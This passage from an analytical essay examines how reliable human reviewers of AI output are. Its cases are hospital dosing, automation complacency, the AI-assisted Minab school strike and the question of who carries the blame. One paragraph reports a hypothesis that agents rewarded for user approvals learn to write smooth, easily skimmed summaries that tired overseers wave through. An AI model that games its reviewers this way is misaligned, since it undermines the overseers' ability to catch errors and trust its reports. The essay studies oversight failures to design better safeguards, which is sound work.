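Reviewers in the experiments on AI errors missed at least a third of them, and that rate would also put lethal dosing errors in C3. A hospital that followed the carmakers' rule would then hold its dosing system to the same standard as if no pharmacist were there. The comparison is loose, because a driver notices a brake failure at once but has seconds to react, whereas a pharmacist has more time but may notice nothing. The hospital can also choose and train its pharmacists, while carmakers have to plan for almost anyone with a licence. Still, the class under ISO 26262 depends on how many people would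 prevent the harm, so giving them the means to intervene is not enough.

### More people, or less reliance on one person

Engineers hold that the worse the possible harm, the less a system should rely on any one person. Many people assume instead that worse harm calls for more human involvement. Hospitals act on this assumption when they require a second signature for dangerous drugs, and the EU did so when it required two people to confirm biometric matches.

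The views are partly compatible. People can set the dose cap, study the AI system's errors and decide whether to use it for newborns at all. They make these decisions without a queue waiting, and colleagues can review the results. The disagreement is about approval at the last moment. Three pharmacists' signatures would still leave the hospital with about 0.013 deaths a year, under the minimum levels of dependence given earlier, compared with 0.001 if one pharmacist checked the proposals that got past limits that stop 99% of lethal ones.

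The case for more human involvement is strongest for errors nobody foresaw, because a pharmacist might catch them and a dose cap can't. But the hospital can't rely on the pharmacist to catch them, so where an unforeseen error could kill a patient, it seems safer to restrict what the AI system may do.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a reason to expect the gap to widen. An AI agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can read them, so the user starts to skim. People who rarely do the work themselves then lose the skill to spot mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which people become less prepared for a machine's failures as it does more of the work.

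Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that demonstrates it. Some of the evidence for lost skills is also early, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it shows how fast a reviewer's PFD would rise. If the pharmacists' PFD rose from 0.1 to 0.2 over a few years, deaths would double without any change in the AI system, and only a repeated test would reveal why.

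Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for its user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise while a plan is under way. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt. They accept that better explanations and logs would solve part of the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no screen design can fix a shift that is too long.

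Their remedies would keep people involved. Developers could reserve approval for actions that need judgement and let software check the rest. Employers could enforce breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. The hospital could adopt most of these, and having staff regularly set doses without AI seems especially sensible if it ever expects to withdraw the system. Another suggestion is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, but this has weaker support because it didn't clearly help in the heart-sound experiment. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that agents require more than a human in the loop.

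Financial regulators have begun to express similar doubts. In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as they used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). Firms have an interest in saying so, because reviewers cost money. But in May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered human oversight of single outputs inadequate and thought it more important for somebody to be accountable for the whole process.

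Holding an executive accountable for a million loan decisions doesn't stop individual bad ones, so accountability for a process is not a barrier. Its advantage is that the executive can slow the system down, withdraw it or pay for engineered limits, which a reviewer working through a queue usually can't do.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The clearest recent example of pressure from speed and volume, though a disputed one, is the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat.

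American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. CSIS, a Washington think tank, credits the system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets.

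The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, a finding also reported in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own inquiry by 26 November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

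The role of AI is less certain. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff trusted the system too much and expected it to flag out-of-date records. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

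An earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cites sources who said that analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. Both accounts can be true, since people could have left the record out of date and then trusted software that relied on it. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision, which would mean that a human barrier was in place and failed.

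A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, about as long as the hospital's pharmacists have for a prescription. Many people worked in parallel, so a reviewer may have had longer. But Torpey reports that the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from such teams reviewed the site before the launch. One person reviewing every target that day would have had to work all 24 hours to spend 86 seconds on each.

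Speed alone doesn't explain the failure. According to Albergotti, the site was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, so there had been time to check it. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. A reviewer who spent an hour on the outdated record might still have approved the strike, just as a pharmacist can't spot a wrong weight by rereading it. The reviewer needed other evidence, such as the school's website or its listing on Google Maps.

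Software could have done that comparison as fast as the targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how some experts now propose automatic checks against public maps that would send anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A reviewer who receives such a warning is responding to something much more like an alarm.

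A PFD can't be calculated from this case, because nobody has published how many wrong targets the reviewers stopped. The case also doesn't show whether a slower campaign with the same records would have spared the school. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often led to civilian deaths before AI too, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing military tasks.

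### When people are owed a human decision

Besides reliability, dignity and accountability are reasons to have a person decide. Someone who could lose a child to foster care or go to prison may have a claim to a decision by another person who can listen to them and understand what they stand to lose. On this view, even a machine that never made a mistake would fail to treat them with dignity. Unlike software, a judge can also be held accountable, by being questioned and removed from office.

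The law recognises some of these claims. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation has to respect this right even if its reviewers rarely catch errors.

These reasons can still hold when the PFD is high, because they don't depend on the person catching errors. But they don't lower the PFD, so an organisation that keeps a person for the sake of dignity still has to find another way to stop errors. For example, a doctor and a dying patient should decide together whether more morphine is worth the drowsiness, while software checks that the decimal point in the dose is in the right place.

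A human decision also has to involve real judgement. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* distinguishes a person who can only let a process continue or stop it from one who exchanges questions and answers with the system throughout. The first adds very little judgement and may lack the courage to stop anything. A patient who is owed a human decision hardly gets one if someone just clicks a button after 90 seconds.

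The paper favours the more involved arrangement but notes a drawback. Frequent exchanges between person and machine make a decision easier to explain but make it harder to tell who was responsible for it. The arrangement that is best for dignity may therefore be worse for accountability, so an organisation should know which of the two it is trying to protect.

### Who carries the blame

A serious objection to setting strict requirements is that people will be blamed for failing to meet them. Suppose the hospital writes "miss at most one lethal dose in 1,000" into the pharmacists' standard and changes nothing else. With a PFD of 0.1, the pharmacists will still approve about one lethal dose a year, and each time a named person will be on record as having broken a written rule. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame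 like this, so that a faulty system can stay in use. Only one of the paper's five categories of failure lies with the person; the others are the machine, the workflow, the interface and outside pressures.

Experiments with mock juries suggest that the concern is realistic. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI system had flagged the problem (72.9% of the time for the bleed and 78.7% for the cancer) than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Doctors who know this may follow the AI system to protect themselves, even when they think it is wrong.

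One reply is that the requirement applies to the hospital's safeguards as a whole. If tests show that the pharmacists miss one lethal dose in ten, the hospital has failed its own requirement before any patient is harmed, and its managers have to act. Leaving out the number wouldn't protect the pharmacists, because after a death a court or an employer would still ask why they missed the error, which would look obvious in hindsight.

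Publishing a miss rate might even help the pharmacists. In the same experiments, fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when the jurors were told the AI system's error rate. Nobody seems to have tested whether a human miss rate has the same effect, but evidence that the hospital knew its pharmacists would miss one lethal dose in ten should make it harder to blame a pharmacist who missed one.

The American Medical Association wants to go further and have laws shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. This would stop suppliers from passing liability for their errors on to doctors. But a complete shield could also protect a doctor who approved everything without reading it, so it would be fairer to protect only doctors who did the check as the hospital designed it.

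These replies fail if the hospital sets the requirement and leaves the pharmacists to meet it by themselves. That is tempting because adding a sentence to a job description costs much less than engineering new limits. Test results can also be misused. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how people oversee AI is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

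The hospital's standard for lethal doses should therefore state two numbers, the 0.001 that all the barriers must achieve together and the 0.1 that it relies on the pharmacists to achieve. It should also authorize the chief pharmacist to suspend the AI system for high-risk drugs whenever tests show that either number is wrong.
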